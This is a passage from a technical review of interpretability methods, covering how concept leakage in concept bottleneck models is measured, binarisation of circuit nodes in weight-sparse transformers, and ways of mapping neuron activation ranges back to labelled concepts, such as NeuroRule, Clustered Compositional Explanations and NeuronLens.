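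The total information in a real-valued feature depends on how finely its value is rounded, so one can't find what the feature carries beyond the named concept by subtracting one bit from the total. Once the rounding step is smaller than the noise, halving the step adds about one more bit, which is only noise. The published measures therefore count only information about something that has a label, either the task's answer or another concept.

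### Information about the task

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* defines leakage as

$$I(y;\hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c),$$

where $y$ is the task label, $c$ the true concepts and $\hat c$ the model's soft values for them. The first term is the uncertainty about the answer that remains when one knows the true concepts. The second is what remains when one also knows the soft values.

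The paper estimates this quantity with decision trees, which sort inputs by a series of thresholds. A first tree predicts the answer from the true yes-or-no concepts. At each leaf, where a path through that tree ends, a second tree splits the inputs further if it can, using the soft values of concepts already used on that path. All the inputs in a leaf have the same yes-or-no value for such a concept, so a useful split on its soft value must rely on leaked information. Both trees have the same minimum leaf size, so the second can't split further merely because its limit is looser. The drop in entropy from the second tree's splits measures the leak.

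Suppose the task is "both concepts present", only $a$ has a label, and the unit for $a$ actually holds $z$. The first tree splits on $a$. In the leaf without red wings, the answer is always no, so no uncertainty remains. In the other leaf, half the answers are yes, and a second split at $z = 5/6$ separates them perfectly, removing 1 bit of uncertainty. This leaf contains half the inputs, so the leakage is 0.5 bits overall. The method also shows where the leakage occurs, here among the birds with red wings.

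### Scores for single concepts and pairs

Parisini and colleagues measure the two kinds of leakage, about the task and about other concepts, separately. Their *concepts-task leakage* score (CTL) for concept $i$ compares how much the predicted value $\hat c_i$ and the true value $c_i$ each tell us about the answer:

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \frac{\max\{0,\; I(\hat c_i; y) - I(c_i; y)\}}{H(y)}.$$

Their *interconcept leakage* score (ICL) makes the same comparison for a pair of concepts. To put the information that two variables share on a scale from 0 to 1, they divide it by the geometric mean of the two entropies:

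$$S(U,V) = \frac{I(U;V)}{\sqrt{H(U)\,H(V)}}, \qquad \mathrm{ICL}_{ij} = \max\{0,\; S(\hat c_i,\hat c_j) - S(c_i,c_j)\}.$$

Subtracting the true values matters because real concepts often occur together. If most birds with red wings have curved beaks, accurate units for these two concepts will share information even without leakage. A model's overall CTL is the average over its concepts, and its overall ICL is the average over pairs of concepts.

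These scores can disagree with the conditional measure. In the following table, the "red wing" unit holds $z$. When $b$ also has a label, a second unit holds exactly $b$.

| Task label | Conditional leakage, only $a$ labelled | Conditional leakage, both labelled | CTL of the "red wing" unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
| $b$ | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 |
| Both present | 0.5 bits | 0 bits | 0.62 |
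| Exactly one present | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 |

The conditional measure falls to zero when both concepts have labels, because the true concepts then determine the answer and the soft values add nothing. A low value can therefore mean that the concept set is complete, even if every unit is a shared feature. CTL still detects the problem in three of the four cases, and ICL detects it in all four when $b$ has its own unit, with a score of $1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.71$.

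CTL and ICL can also give misleading scores. If the "red wing" unit encoded only $b$ and the task were "both present", its CTL would be zero, because the wrong concept is exactly as informative about the answer as the right one. ICL compares units with each other, so it can rise even when neither unit carries any information about the other's concept. For example, two units with values $(2a+c)/3$ and $(2b+c)/3$, where $c$ is an independent third concept, would score 0.5 because they share $c$. And if $b$ has no label and the task doesn't depend on it, as in the first row, neither score can detect it.

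### Do the scores predict what happens under intervention?

Parisini and colleagues tested their scores against the effect of human corrections. They replaced all of a model's concept values with the true ones, then measured how far its accuracy fell below that of a final part trained on true concepts from the start. A model whose final part relies on leaked information should do badly on this test, because the true values don't contain that information.

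Ordinary accuracy can completely fail to reveal that a feature carries information beyond its concept, which is called leakage. Two soft models trained on images of coloured 3D shapes, one with $\lambda = 0.1$ and the other with $\lambda = 0.01$, both had perfect accuracy on the concepts and on the task. When the true concept values replaced the predicted ones, the first model's task accuracy did not change, but the second's fell by 67 percentage points. CTL and ICL correctly identified the leakier model in this pair and in two similar pairs.

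They then trained at least 60 models on each of several datasets, varying $\lambda$ and using either probabilities or unbounded scores as concept values. For comparison, they included an earlier measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, which trains a small network to predict each concept from every other concept's unit.

| Measure | Correlation with the shortfall, eight settings | Settings with $p < 0.05$ |
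|---|---|---|
| CTL | 0.49 to 0.84 | 8 |
| ICL | 0.41 to 0.86 | 5 |
| Oracle Impurity Score | −0.06 to 0.82 | 3 |

This is good evidence for CTL, which beat the older score in every setting, but weaker evidence for ICL, which did so in only five, despite the paper's statement that both scores systematically outperform the older one. Even CTL explains only 25% to 70% of the variation in the shortfall, and its lowest correlation was on real images of skin lesions. Changing $\lambda$ affects both leakage and the response to corrections, so some correlation is unsurprising. The older score has a more basic flaw, because it was clearly above zero for models that pass on only hard values and so can't leak through soft ones. CTL and ICL were close to zero for these models.

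Strengthening concept training by raising $\lambda$ reduced leakage, but only to a minimum above zero, and this minimum was higher for unbounded scores than for probabilities. When $\lambda$ exceeded about 10, only three of five training runs on a small synthetic task reached 90% task accuracy, and leakage on the 3D shapes rose again. Removing some of the concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Using a final layer too simple for the task increased it in 7 of 9, presumably because the concept units had to perform some of the computation that the layer could not.

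### Estimating information from limited data

All of these formulas use exact probabilities, but researchers have to estimate them from a finite number of inputs, which is harder when the feature is real-valued.

The simplest approach is to sort the feature's values into bins and count. With two bins that meet at 1/2, $z$ appears to carry one bit about $a$ and nothing about $b$, because each bin contains equal numbers of birds with and without a curved beak. Four bins give the right answer. A code with more levels needs more bins, but then each bin contains fewer inputs and chance differences between bins look like information. For a feature that is unrelated to a balanced yes-or-no concept, the expected false reading is roughly

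$$\frac{K-1}{2N\ln 2}\ \text{bits}$$

with $K$ bins and $N$ inputs. With 50 bins and 500 inputs this is 0.07 bits, and with 10,000 inputs it is below 0.004. Too few bins can therefore hide a shared feature, and too many can create the appearance of one.

Parisini and colleagues avoid bins by using the distances between neighbouring data points to estimate how densely the values are packed. The bias of this method depends on how many numbers make up each variable, so one can't use it to compare a concept represented by a list of 16 numbers with a true label that is a single number. ICL also divides by the entropy of the units, which depends on the resolution. It seems safest to compare ICL scores only between models measured in the same way.

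*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) uses the same conditional measure as the tree-based paper but estimates it with two classifiers. One predicts $y$ from the true concepts, and the other from the true concepts and the soft values together. The leakage estimate is the difference between their average log losses, a standard penalty for assigning low probability to the right answer.

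Giving the second classifier the true concepts makes some codes much easier to detect. Since $b = 3z - 2a$, a weighted-sum classifier can recover $b$ from $z$ and $a$, although a linear probe on $z$ alone does no better than guessing. This classifier would still fail on the reordered code, because $b$ switches on as $z$ rises when $a$ is absent but switches off when $a$ is present. A decision-tree method can handle both codes.

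Makonnen and colleagues tested the estimator on artificial data in which they controlled the leak. Some input properties determined the true concepts, while others leaked into the soft values and influenced the answer. They varied the number of leaking properties across 30 levels. They also varied the dataset size from 500 to 10,000 examples, and used 50 or 200 concepts and two noise levels. The estimates nearly always fell as the true leak shrank, but they were less stable with little data or much noise. XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, was the most reliable of the three classifiers they tried. Random forests, which also combine decision trees, were the least reliable and often gave negative estimates.

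Negative leakage is impossible, since extra information can't increase the true uncertainty about the answer. But an imperfect classifier can do worse with extra inputs, for example by fitting chance patterns in them. Each classifier's loss is, on average, at least as high as the entropy it estimates, so the difference between the two losses can overestimate leakage if the classifier trained on the true concepts is weak, or underestimate it if the one trained on the combined inputs is weak.

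The tests show that the estimates usually rank models in the right order, but Makonnen and colleagues did not check whether the number of bits is correct. Almost all the data was synthetic. In a preliminary test on jointly trained concept bottleneck models, again with synthetic data, estimated leakage fell as $\lambda$ rose, in line with the results from CTL and ICL.

### A low score for a model that bypasses its concepts

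Leakage scores measure what information the concept values contain, which matters only if the model uses those values to reach its answer. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using generated images of two types of fictional robot, which differ in body parts such as head and foot shape. The standard test used 12 concepts of the kind annotators might list. A robot's type depended partly on whether its feet were pointy, but the concepts covered only six of the ten foot shapes, so 40% of the test robots had feet that no concept described.

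They compared four architectures. The standard concept bottleneck model passes on one value per concept. A concept embedding model (CEM) passes on a list of numbers for each concept, and a probabilistic model (ProbCBM) represents each concept as a bell-shaped distribution over such lists. An energy-based model (ECBM) learns to detect concepts and predict the label together from one shared encoding of the image.

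They also intervened on each model by rounding its own answers to yes or no. This doesn't change the model's answer about any concept, so any loss of accuracy must come from losing other information. The last column gives the change in accuracy on the robots that the intervention affected.

| Architecture | CTL | ICL | Change with the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.052 | 0.012 | 0.0 points |
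| CEM | 0.098 | 0.024 | −18.0 points |
| ProbCBM | 0.108 | 0.041 | −17.7 points |
| ECBM | 0.002 | 0.000 | −6.0 points |

ECBM's leakage scores are close to zero. Until someone intervenes, ECBM predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts, so its concept values don't have to carry extra information. An intervention makes the model switch to its concept values, and its accuracy drops. The scores are therefore correct about the concept values but are almost no guide to how the model reaches its answer.

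In the standard model, by contrast, rounding the concept values does not hurt performance, even though they contain some extra information about the label. This is probably because the model's final part learned from true yes-or-no labels and so did not learn to rely on anything else. The scores come from a single training run, so the exact figures matter less than the contrast with the last column, which averages over ten runs.

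CEMs have a milder form of ECBM's problem. Besides its lists of numbers, a CEM computes a probability for each concept, and one can calculate CTL and ICL from these probabilities. Parisini and colleagues found that both scores fell as concept training became stronger, while the lists that the later layers receive carried more information about other concepts. A leakage measurement therefore has to cover everything that the later layers receive. Good behaviour under intervention doesn't rule out leakage either, since CEMs with severe leakage can respond well to corrections.

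### Forcing every value to be one of two

A more direct test is to reduce each feature to one bit and see whether the network still works. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, using small language models trained on Python code. They forced most of the connection weights to be zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models, so that each unit had only a few connections.

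For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string, the researchers searched for the smallest *circuit*, the set of nodes that could do the task to a fixed standard with every other node frozen at its average value. They then put a step function at each node in the circuit, so that it could pass on only two values, a lower one, $\ell$, if its original value was below the midpoint between the two, and a higher one, $r$, otherwise. To choose starting values for $\ell$ and $r$, they tried thresholds a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the node's observed range, averaged the values on each side, and kept the pair that hurt performance least. They then gradually changed each node's output from its original values to the hard step, while $\ell$ and $r$ adjusted. All circuits started at the same loss, so the loss after this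 process measures how much the task depended on finer differences in the nodes' values.

Circuits for many tasks, but not all, still worked after the change. The results were noisy but showed two general trends. Circuits became easier to binarise when the total number of weights grew and the number of nonzero weights stayed fixed, and also when a model of fixed size had more nonzero weights, although this made the circuits larger. A plausible explanation is that encoding several distinctions in one node saves nodes and connections, so models do it more when either is scarce. This would match the pressure that a narrow bottleneck creates, but Gao and colleagues did not test this explanation.

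Unlike mutual information, this test measures what the network uses. If later layers read only $a$ from $z$, replacing $z$ with two values doesn't raise the loss, even though the original feature also contained $b$. If they read both, the loss must rise, because two values can't distinguish four combinations. The test needs no concept labels, which is a considerable advantage in language models. But a node can pass and still be polysemantic if it switches on for either of two unrelated concepts. A node can also fail because it holds a single graded quantity. For example, some nodes in these models had values that grew steadily through the text so that the model would pay more attention to recent words.

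#### A node with three values

One node that resisted binarisation belongs to a circuit for closing lists in Python. A list inside another list needs two closing brackets where a simple list needs one, so the model has to keep track of nesting. Gao and colleagues worked out the steps:

1. An early unit responds to each opening bracket.
2. An attention head, a component that combines information from different positions in the text, averages this response over everything so far and writes the result to a single number.
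3. A later head applies a threshold to that number and signals for a double bracket only if it is high enough.

The number falls in one range for text outside a list, another for text inside a simple list and a third for text inside a nested list. This is among the clearest published cases of a trained number with distinct value ranges, and the circuit shows how a later layer uses them. However, the ranges have a natural order. Text inside a nested list is always inside a list, so one threshold is enough for each of the two yes-or-no concepts, "inside a list" and "inside a nested list". The single name "nesting depth" describes the node well, but no single name would describe a feature like $z$ well.

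But the value is an average, so it depends on the list's length as well as its depth. In a long list, opening brackets make up a smaller share of the text, which lowers the value. Gao and colleagues predicted that the value for a sufficiently long nested list would fall into the range for a simple list, and the model did close such lists with too few brackets. Adding unmatched opening brackets in a comment made it use too many. These failures are strong evidence that the model relies on the value ranges. Long nested lists caused the same error in ordinary dense models of similar ability, which suggests that they use a similar average but doesn't prove that they keep it in one number.

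### Whether separate ranges count as one concept per feature

Researchers disagree about how to score a feature whose concepts occupy clearly separate ranges of values. The disagreement matters most for sparse autoencoders, which are meant to produce features with a single meaning.

Fereidouni and colleagues, who compared autoencoder features with ordinary neurons, count separation in a feature's favour. Their separability score uses the *Jensen–Shannon distance* between the distributions of a feature's values for different concepts. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with average $M = (P+Q)/2$, it is

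$$d(P,Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac12 D(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12 D(Q\,\|\,M)}, \qquad D(P\,\|\,M) = \sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{M(x)}.$$

The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. Autoencoder features scored higher than the neurons of the original models, and Fereidouni and colleagues treat this as progress towards features with one meaning. They reason that one can then suppress a concept by acting only on its range of values.

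Gao and colleagues, by contrast, list features that don't reduce to two values among the limitations of their models, because a full explanation must then cover how strongly a feature is active as well as when. Parisini and colleagues are stricter about concept bottleneck models, treating extra clumps in a concept's values as a sign of leakage even when each clump is perfectly distinct.

In the bird example, separability is the distance between a feature's values for birds with a red wing and its values for birds with a curved beak. These groups overlap because some birds have both traits. A feature that holds only $a$ scores 0.56, while the shared feature $z$ scores 0.71. When the groups are limited to birds with only one of these traits, both features score a perfect 1. Separability therefore doesn't distinguish a feature with one meaning from a feature with several well-organised meanings,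 and it can even be higher for the second.

Fereidouni and colleagues' argument works best when concepts exclude each other, as parts of speech largely do for a single word in context. The feature then has one meaning at a time, and a list of its ranges describes it fully. When concepts can occur together, some ranges stand for combinations, and suppressing one of those ranges affects every concept in its combination.

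High separability is evidence that one can recover concepts from a feature, but it seems a poor measure of whether the feature has a single meaning. A feature that means only $a$ should have a high $I(z;a)$ and an $I(z;b \mid a)$ close to zero, where the second term is the information the feature gives about $b$ once $a$ is known. A dedicated red-wing feature meets both conditions, but for $z$ the second term is a full bit.

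Intervention can also test whether supposed ranges are real. *Causal scrubbing*, a method for checking explanations of networks, swaps one value for another within a range, which should leave the network's performance unchanged if the two values have the same meaning. Gao and colleagues report that their models pass this test on some tasks but not consistently. Where a model fails, even an accurate list of value ranges would leave out differences that the network uses.

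## Mapping value ranges back to concepts

Interpreting a shared feature requires a table that matches its value ranges to concepts. For $z = (2a+b)/3$, this table follows from the formula. For a trained feature, researchers have to infer it from the feature's values, the inputs that produce them, and any available labels.

### Rules from clustered activations

An early procedure for mapping value ranges back to concepts comes from database research. In *NeuroRule*, Lu, Setiono and Liu (1995) wanted to turn a trained classifier into if-then rules that a person could check. The hidden units' practically continuous values made this difficult, so the method replaces each unit's values with a few typical ones.

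Their main example uses artificial records of people, with attributes such as age, salary and commission. A person belongs to Group A in any of the following cases, and otherwise to Group B:

- under 40, with a salary of 50,000 to 100,000
- from 40 to 59, with a salary of 75,000 to 125,000
- 60 or over, with a salary of 25,000 to 75,000

Lu and colleagues turned the attributes into yes-or-no inputs such as "salary of at least 100,000". They trained a network with four hidden units on 1,000 records, then removed connections for as long as accuracy stayed above 90%. This left three hidden units and 17 connections. (The paper gives the original number as 386, but four units with 87 inputs and two outputs each have 356.)

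The rules then come out in four steps:

1. Cluster each hidden unit's values. Going through the training records in order, put each value in the nearest existing cluster if it lies within a distance $\varepsilon$, and otherwise start a new cluster. Replace every value with the average of its cluster. If the network's accuracy drops below the required level, reduce $\varepsilon$ and start again.
2. List all combinations of cluster averages, compute the network's output for each, and write rules that lead from the hidden units to the output.
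3. For each cluster that appears in those rules, find the inputs that produce it, and write rules for these too.
4. Substitute the rules from step 3 into those from step 2, so that the hidden units drop out.

With $\varepsilon = 0.6$, the three units in the example had these clusters:

| Hidden unit | Inputs left after pruning | Cluster averages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −1, 0, 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0, 1 |
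| 3 | 5 | −1, 0.24, 1 |

There are $3 \times 2 \times 3 = 18$ combinations, and five of them lead to Group A. Three rules cover these five, including "Group A if unit 2 is 0 and unit 3 is −1". Unit 2 is 0 when the person is under 40 and earns less than 100,000. Unit 3 is −1 when the person gets no commission, or is at least 60 and earns at least 25,000. Substituting these conditions into the rule gives two candidates. Lu and colleagues discard one because it requires a person to be both under 40 and at least 60. The other is "under 40, salary below 100,000, no commission". In this data only people who earn 75,000 or more get no commission, so the rule covers salaries from 75,000 to 100,000.

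This rule and three others found in the same way reproduce the original definition of Group A exactly. C4.5, a standard decision-tree program, produced 18 rules from the same data. The two methods were about equally accurate across eight tasks of this kind.

The rules from step 3 also show that a range can correspond to a group that a rule describes exactly but that has no convenient name. For example, Unit 1 is −1 for anyone who gets a commission, and also for people between 40 and 60 who get no commission and earn less than 125,000.

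#### Where rule extraction fails

The accuracy check is probably the most useful part of the method, because it bases the number of ranges on the distinctions the network needs. The binarisation test of Gao and colleagues is similar but allows only two values. However, the check can miss rare concepts. If curved beaks occur in 1% of inputs, merging the ranges of $z$ that differ only in $b$ lowers accuracy by at most one percentage point, which a 90% threshold could easily allow.

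The clusters also depend on the order of the records. Suppose a unit takes the values −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.6. If 0 comes first, all three values end up in one cluster. If −0.5 comes first, 0 joins it, but 0.5 is too far away and starts a second cluster.

The most serious problem is the number of combinations, which is the product of the numbers of ranges:

| Hidden units | Two ranges each | Three ranges each | Five ranges each |
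|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 27 | 125 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 59,049 | 9.8 million |
| 20 | 1.0 million | 3.5 billion | 95 trillion |

One could list only the combinations that occur in the data, at most 1,000 for 1,000 records, but the rules would then not cover the other combinations. A similar problem arises with the inputs, since a unit with $n$ yes-or-no inputs can receive $2^n$ patterns. When a unit has too many inputs, Lu and colleagues train a small extra network to predict the unit's cluster, prune that network, and extract rules from it. They needed this for a genetics problem with 60 attributes.

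The main example was also unusually easy. After pruning, unit 2 had only two yes-or-no inputs, so it could take at most four values, and the other two units could take at most 16 and 32. The values of a unit with thousands of real-valued inputs are much harder to cluster.

### A formula for each range

Substituting back to the inputs works only if the inputs are meaningful. An image network's inputs are pixels, and a rule about pixels would explain very little. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) describes the ranges with labelled concepts instead. Its method builds on Network Dissection, which names a neuron from its top 0.5% of values, and on a later version by Mu and Andreas, which replaces the single name with a logical formula.

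It requires a trained network and a set of images in which people have marked where each concept appears. For one neuron, the steps are as follows:

1. Collect the neuron's nonzero values at every location in every image. Sort them into five clusters with K-means, an algorithm that places five centres so that the values lie as close as possible to their nearest centre. The smallest and largest values in a cluster are the ends of its range.
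2. For each range, mark the locations where the neuron's value falls inside it.
3. Find the formula that best matches the marked locations. A formula combines up to three concepts with OR, AND and AND NOT.

The match is the intersection over union,

$$\mathrm{IoU}(L,\tau_1,\tau_2) = \frac{\sum_x \big|M_{[\tau_1,\tau_2]}(x)\cap S(x,L)\big|}{\sum_x \big|M_{[\tau_1,\tau_2]}(x)\cup S(x,L)\big|},$$

where $M_{[\tau_1,\tau_2]}(x)$ is the set of locations in image $x$ with values in the range, and $S(x,L)$ the set of locations that satisfy the formula $L$. The search builds longer formulas from the best shorter ones. To save time, it first computes an optimistic estimate of each formula's score and skips any formula whose estimate is below the best score so far. In a test on the highest range, this reduced the average number of formulas to score per neuron from about 40,000 to 129, and the time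 from about an hour to less than two minutes.

This procedure could describe $z$ completely. The values 1/3, 2/3 and 1 would get the formulas "curved beak AND NOT red wing", "red wing AND NOT curved beak" and "red wing AND curved beak". With more clusters than levels, the procedure would split some levels in two, but both halves would get the same formula. The labels would have to apply to whole images, because if people had marked the wing and the beak separately, no location would show both, and "red wing AND curved beak" would match nothing.

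#### What the formulas show

La Rosa and colleagues applied the method to the last layer of ResNet18, an image classifier trained to recognise scenes. Neuron 368 responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges of its activation. Neuron 455 responded to streets across its whole range, in more specific settings as its activation rose.

They then inspected 128 randomly chosen neurons by hand and counted a neuron as having one meaning only if the formulas for all its ranges were related. About 85% failed this test. Mu and Andreas, who had looked only at the top range, found unrelated concepts in 31% of neurons. La Rosa and colleagues warn that the inspection was subjective and the figures are only an indication.

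The increase from 31% to 85% is also less informative because each neuron now has five ranges tested, and one incoherent formula is enough to count against it. If each range independently had a 31% chance of an incoherent formula, 84% of neurons would have at least one such formula. The result is good evidence that the top range gives an incomplete picture of a neuron, but it doesn't show that particular ranges are dedicated to particular concepts.

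Some ranges don't seem to mean anything. In the lowest range, 93% of neurons got one of a few recurring formulas, such as "black OR blue OR grey". The figure was 37% in the second-lowest range and at most 1% in the top three. When La Rosa and colleagues ran the method on untrained networks, they got such formulas in every range, so these formulas are the method's default output when values don't track anything in particular. The uninformative values are those near zero. In DenseNet161, whose values in the layer tested could be negative, the middle range got default formulas 95% of the time.

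Unfortunately, the overlap score doesn't expose these ranges. The average IoU was 0.27 for the lowest range and 0.09 for the highest, so the least informative formulas scored best. This is because large areas overlap by chance. If a range covers a fraction $p$ of all locations and a formula covers an unrelated fraction $q$, the expected IoU is about

$$\frac{pq}{p + q - pq}.$$

With $p = q = 0.4$ this is 0.25, and with $p = q = 0.1$ it is 0.05. A score therefore means little without a comparison to chance or to an untrained network.

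La Rosa and colleagues also hid everything in each image except the regions that satisfy the formula, and measured how similar the neuron's values in the range remained. The average similarity was between 0.53 and 0.68, and was highest for the second-lowest range. This test has the same weakness, since a formula that covers most of the image leaves most of it visible.

The low and middle ranges affect the network's output. Masking the values in any one range changed 10% to 14% of predictions, and the lowest range had the smallest effect. But this doesn't show that later layers treat the ranges as different concepts, because removing part of a graded feature would change predictions too. La Rosa and colleagues also found that lower values often occur around the object that produces the highest values. A middle range with the formula "building OR sky" could therefore be the edge of a response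 to one object and not a second concept.

### An interval for each concept

NeuronLens, which Haider and colleagues published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, works in the opposite direction. It starts from a labelled concept and finds the interval that the concept's values occupy:

1. Run the model on inputs that have the concept, and compute the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each neuron's values.
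2. Assign the range $[\mu - 2.5\sigma,\ \mu + 2.5\sigma]$ to the concept. If the values follow a bell curve, this contains almost 99% of them.
3. Select the neurons with the largest average values on the concept, ignoring sign. In the main experiments, this was the top half of the layer in GPT-2 and the top 30% in Llama.
4. To erase the concept, set a selected neuron to zero whenever its value falls inside its range, and leave it alone otherwise.

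Haider and colleagues compared this with setting the selected neurons to zero on every input. Ideally, the model would stop recognising the target class but still recognise all the others. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell on AG-News, which has four news topics, and DBPedia-14, which has 14 categories of encyclopaedia article.

| Model and dataset | Target class, whole neuron | Target class, range only | Other classes, whole neuron | Other classes, range only |
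|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, AG-News | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, DBPedia-14 | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama, AG-News | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama, DBPedia-14 | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

Erasing only the range removed the target class almost as well as erasing the whole neuron, and did less damage to the other classes. In Llama, though, the other classes still lost about half to two thirds of their accuracy, so the erasure was far from selective. Range erasure did much less harm to general language ability. Llama's perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly it predicts each next word, rose from 7.0 to 8.0 after range erasure for AG-News, compared with 12.8 after whole-neuron erasure.

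Range erasure does not always harm other concepts less than whole-neuron erasure does. For one of the four news topics in GPT-2, range erasure lowered performance on the other topics by 8.0 points, compared with 2.4 for whole-neuron erasure. These experiments also used a late layer, where the concepts are easiest to separate. In layer 10 of GPT-2, on a dataset of emotions, range erasure lowered performance on the other emotions by an average of 23 points, compared with 14 for whole-neuron erasure, although range erasure also removed more of the target emotion.

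Range erasure also helped with sparse autoencoder features. Using Gemma-2-2B and DBPedia-14, Haider and colleagues selected 81 features per concept from a dictionary of about 16,000, and 59 per concept from one of about 65,000. Performance on the target class fell about equally whether they erased a range or the whole feature.

| Dictionary | Fall in other classes, whole feature | Fall in other classes, range only | Rise in perplexity, whole feature | Rise in perplexity, range only |
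|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 features | 16.9 points | 14.0 points | 9.5 | 1.0 |
| 65,000 features | 17.5 points | 9.8 points | 6.2 | 0.3 |

Haider and colleagues take this as a sign that the features are not strictly monosemantic. They may be right, but part of the benefit is automatic, because erasing a range changes fewer values than erasing the whole feature and so disturbs the model less. A stricter comparison would erase another range of the same feature that occurs just as often.

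#### How NeuronLens would treat a range code

NeuronLens would handle the two concepts in $z$ differently. The inputs with $a$ have values of 2/3 and 1, so $\mu = 5/6$ and $\sigma = 1/6$. The range runs from about 0.42 to 1.25, which includes both levels with $a$ and excludes both without it. Setting values in this range to zero would still erase $b$ from every bird that has both concepts.

The inputs with $b$ have values of 1/3 and 1, so $\mu = 2/3$ and $\sigma = 1/3$. The range now runs from −0.17 to 1.5 and covers all of the feature's values, so erasing the range is the same as erasing the whole neuron. A narrower range would be no better, because it would still be centred on 2/3. That is the value for a bird with a red wing and no curved beak, so the method would assign "curved beak" to a value where it is absent.

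NeuronLens gives each concept a single interval of the feature's values. Clustered Compositional Explanations instead gives each interval a logical formula made of concepts, so the same concept can appear in several separate intervals.

### Telling a range code from a graded feature

The results for NeuronLens could come from graded features alone, without the network treating value ranges as separate symbols. In the earlier example, a feature's values have a mean of 0.5 when a concept is present and 0.4 when it is absent, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. The concept's range, 0.25 to 0.75, contains 93% of the values without the concept. Range erasure leaves the other 7% unchanged, which is already slightly better than whole-neuron erasure. If the means were two standard deviations apart, it would leave 31% unchanged, and at three standard deviations, 69%. The benefit grows smoothly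 with the distance between the means.

High separability doesn't show that a feature encodes several concepts either, since a graded feature can also have well-separated means. A better test is whether a concept switches on, off and on again as the feature's value rises.

For a graded feature this can't happen. Suppose that its values follow bell curves with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ when the concept is present and absent, with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the concept is present half the time. The log odds that the concept is present, given a value $v$, are then

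$$\log\frac{P(\text{present}\mid v)}{P(\text{absent}\mid v)} = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sigma^2}\left(v-\frac{\mu_1+\mu_0}{2}\right).$$

This is a straight line, so the concept becomes steadily more or less likely as the value rises. If the two standard deviations differ, the line becomes a parabola, which can cross zero twice. For example, if the values are narrowly distributed when the concept is present and widely distributed around the same range when it is absent, the concept is likely in the middle and unlikely at both ends. But $b$ is off, on, off and on along $z$, which takes three crossings, one more than two bell curves can produce.

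The test also works when the ranges are too blurred to see. It involves sorting the inputs by value, dividing them into groups, and plotting how often the concept occurs in each group. Adding bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to $z$ merges its four levels into one broad hump, so its histogram would look much like that of a graded feature. Yet $b$ is present in 67% of inputs with a value near 1/3 and in only 33% of those near 2/3. This reversal disappears only when the standard deviation reaches about 0.32, almost the full distance between levels.

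A single rise and fall is weaker evidence, and unequal spreads are only one reason. In a Llama neuron that Haider and colleagues examined, texts near the lower end of the range for science and technology mixed in sport and world news, those near the middle were about computer chips, and those near the upper end leaned towards business. Science and technology appears and then disappears as the neuron's value rises, but the middle step of any ordered scale would do the same. The test also needs concepts that can occur together, and these topics can't.

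A reversal in the data shows that the feature contains the concept in this form, but not that the network uses it. Testing that requires an intervention: setting the feature to the centre of each range in turn, with the input's other values fixed, and observing an output that depends on $b$. With a code like $z$, the output should switch off, on, off and on, and moving the feature within a range should change almost nothing. With a graded feature, the output should change gradually in one direction. The output should be a yes-or-no answer about $b$ itself, because in a choice among several classes, the probability of a middle class can rise and fall even when every class's score changes linearly.

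By this standard, the hidden units in the NeuroRule example are ordered scales in their effect on the output. For every setting of the other two units, the score for Group A falls or stays the same as unit 3 moves from −1 to 0.24 to 1. The score moves in only one direction because the output layer computes one weighted sum and passes it through an increasing function.

For most of the language-model neurons that Haider and colleagues tested, the activations for each concept form a single bell curve. This is evidence against codes like $z$ and supports giving each concept one continuous interval. Neuron 368 in ResNet18, whose concepts include windmills and closets, looks like a better candidate for a range code, but the published formulas don't include either version of this test.

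### Choosing and using the ranges

Using too few ranges hides some concepts, but using too many mostly repeats the same ones. When La Rosa and colleagues increased the number of clusters from 5 to 10 or 15, fewer than about 30% of the labels were new and the scores fell slightly. The width of a range also affects its label. La Rosa (2024), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods*, reports that widening the top range produced more colour labels and fewer scene labels. A sensible rule, based on NeuroRule's accuracy check, is to start with two ranges and add more until the network works about as well with each range's average as with the original values. If that takes too many ranges to manage, a graded description of the feature is probably more accurate.

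K-means will divide any feature's values into five ranges, even if there are no gaps between them. La Rosa and colleagues still prefer it to cutting at fixed percentiles, which can split the values for one concept between two ranges so that neither range matches the concept well. Plotting the values first helps show whether a boundary falls in a densely populated region, where it would separate inputs that the network may treat almost identically.

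Where the values for different concepts overlap, a probability is more informative than a range. In the graded example with means of 0.4 and 0.5, a value of 0.5 lies at the very centre of the concept's range, but the concept is present in only 62% of such cases. For erasure, Haider and colleagues propose *adaptive dampening*, which treats the boundaries less abruptly. Inside the range it replaces a value $v$ with

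$$0.5 \cdot \frac{|v-\mu|}{2.5\,\sigma} \cdot v,$$

so a value at the mean becomes zero and one at the edge is halved. For one category in DBPedia-14, this cost the other categories 22 points, compared with 28 for multiplying every value in the range by a fixed factor, and the target category lost about 93 points either way. The values just outside the range still stay as they were, so a jump remains at the edge. For a code like $z$, this form of dampening would be a mistake for $b$, because it suppresses most strongly the level where $b$ is absent.

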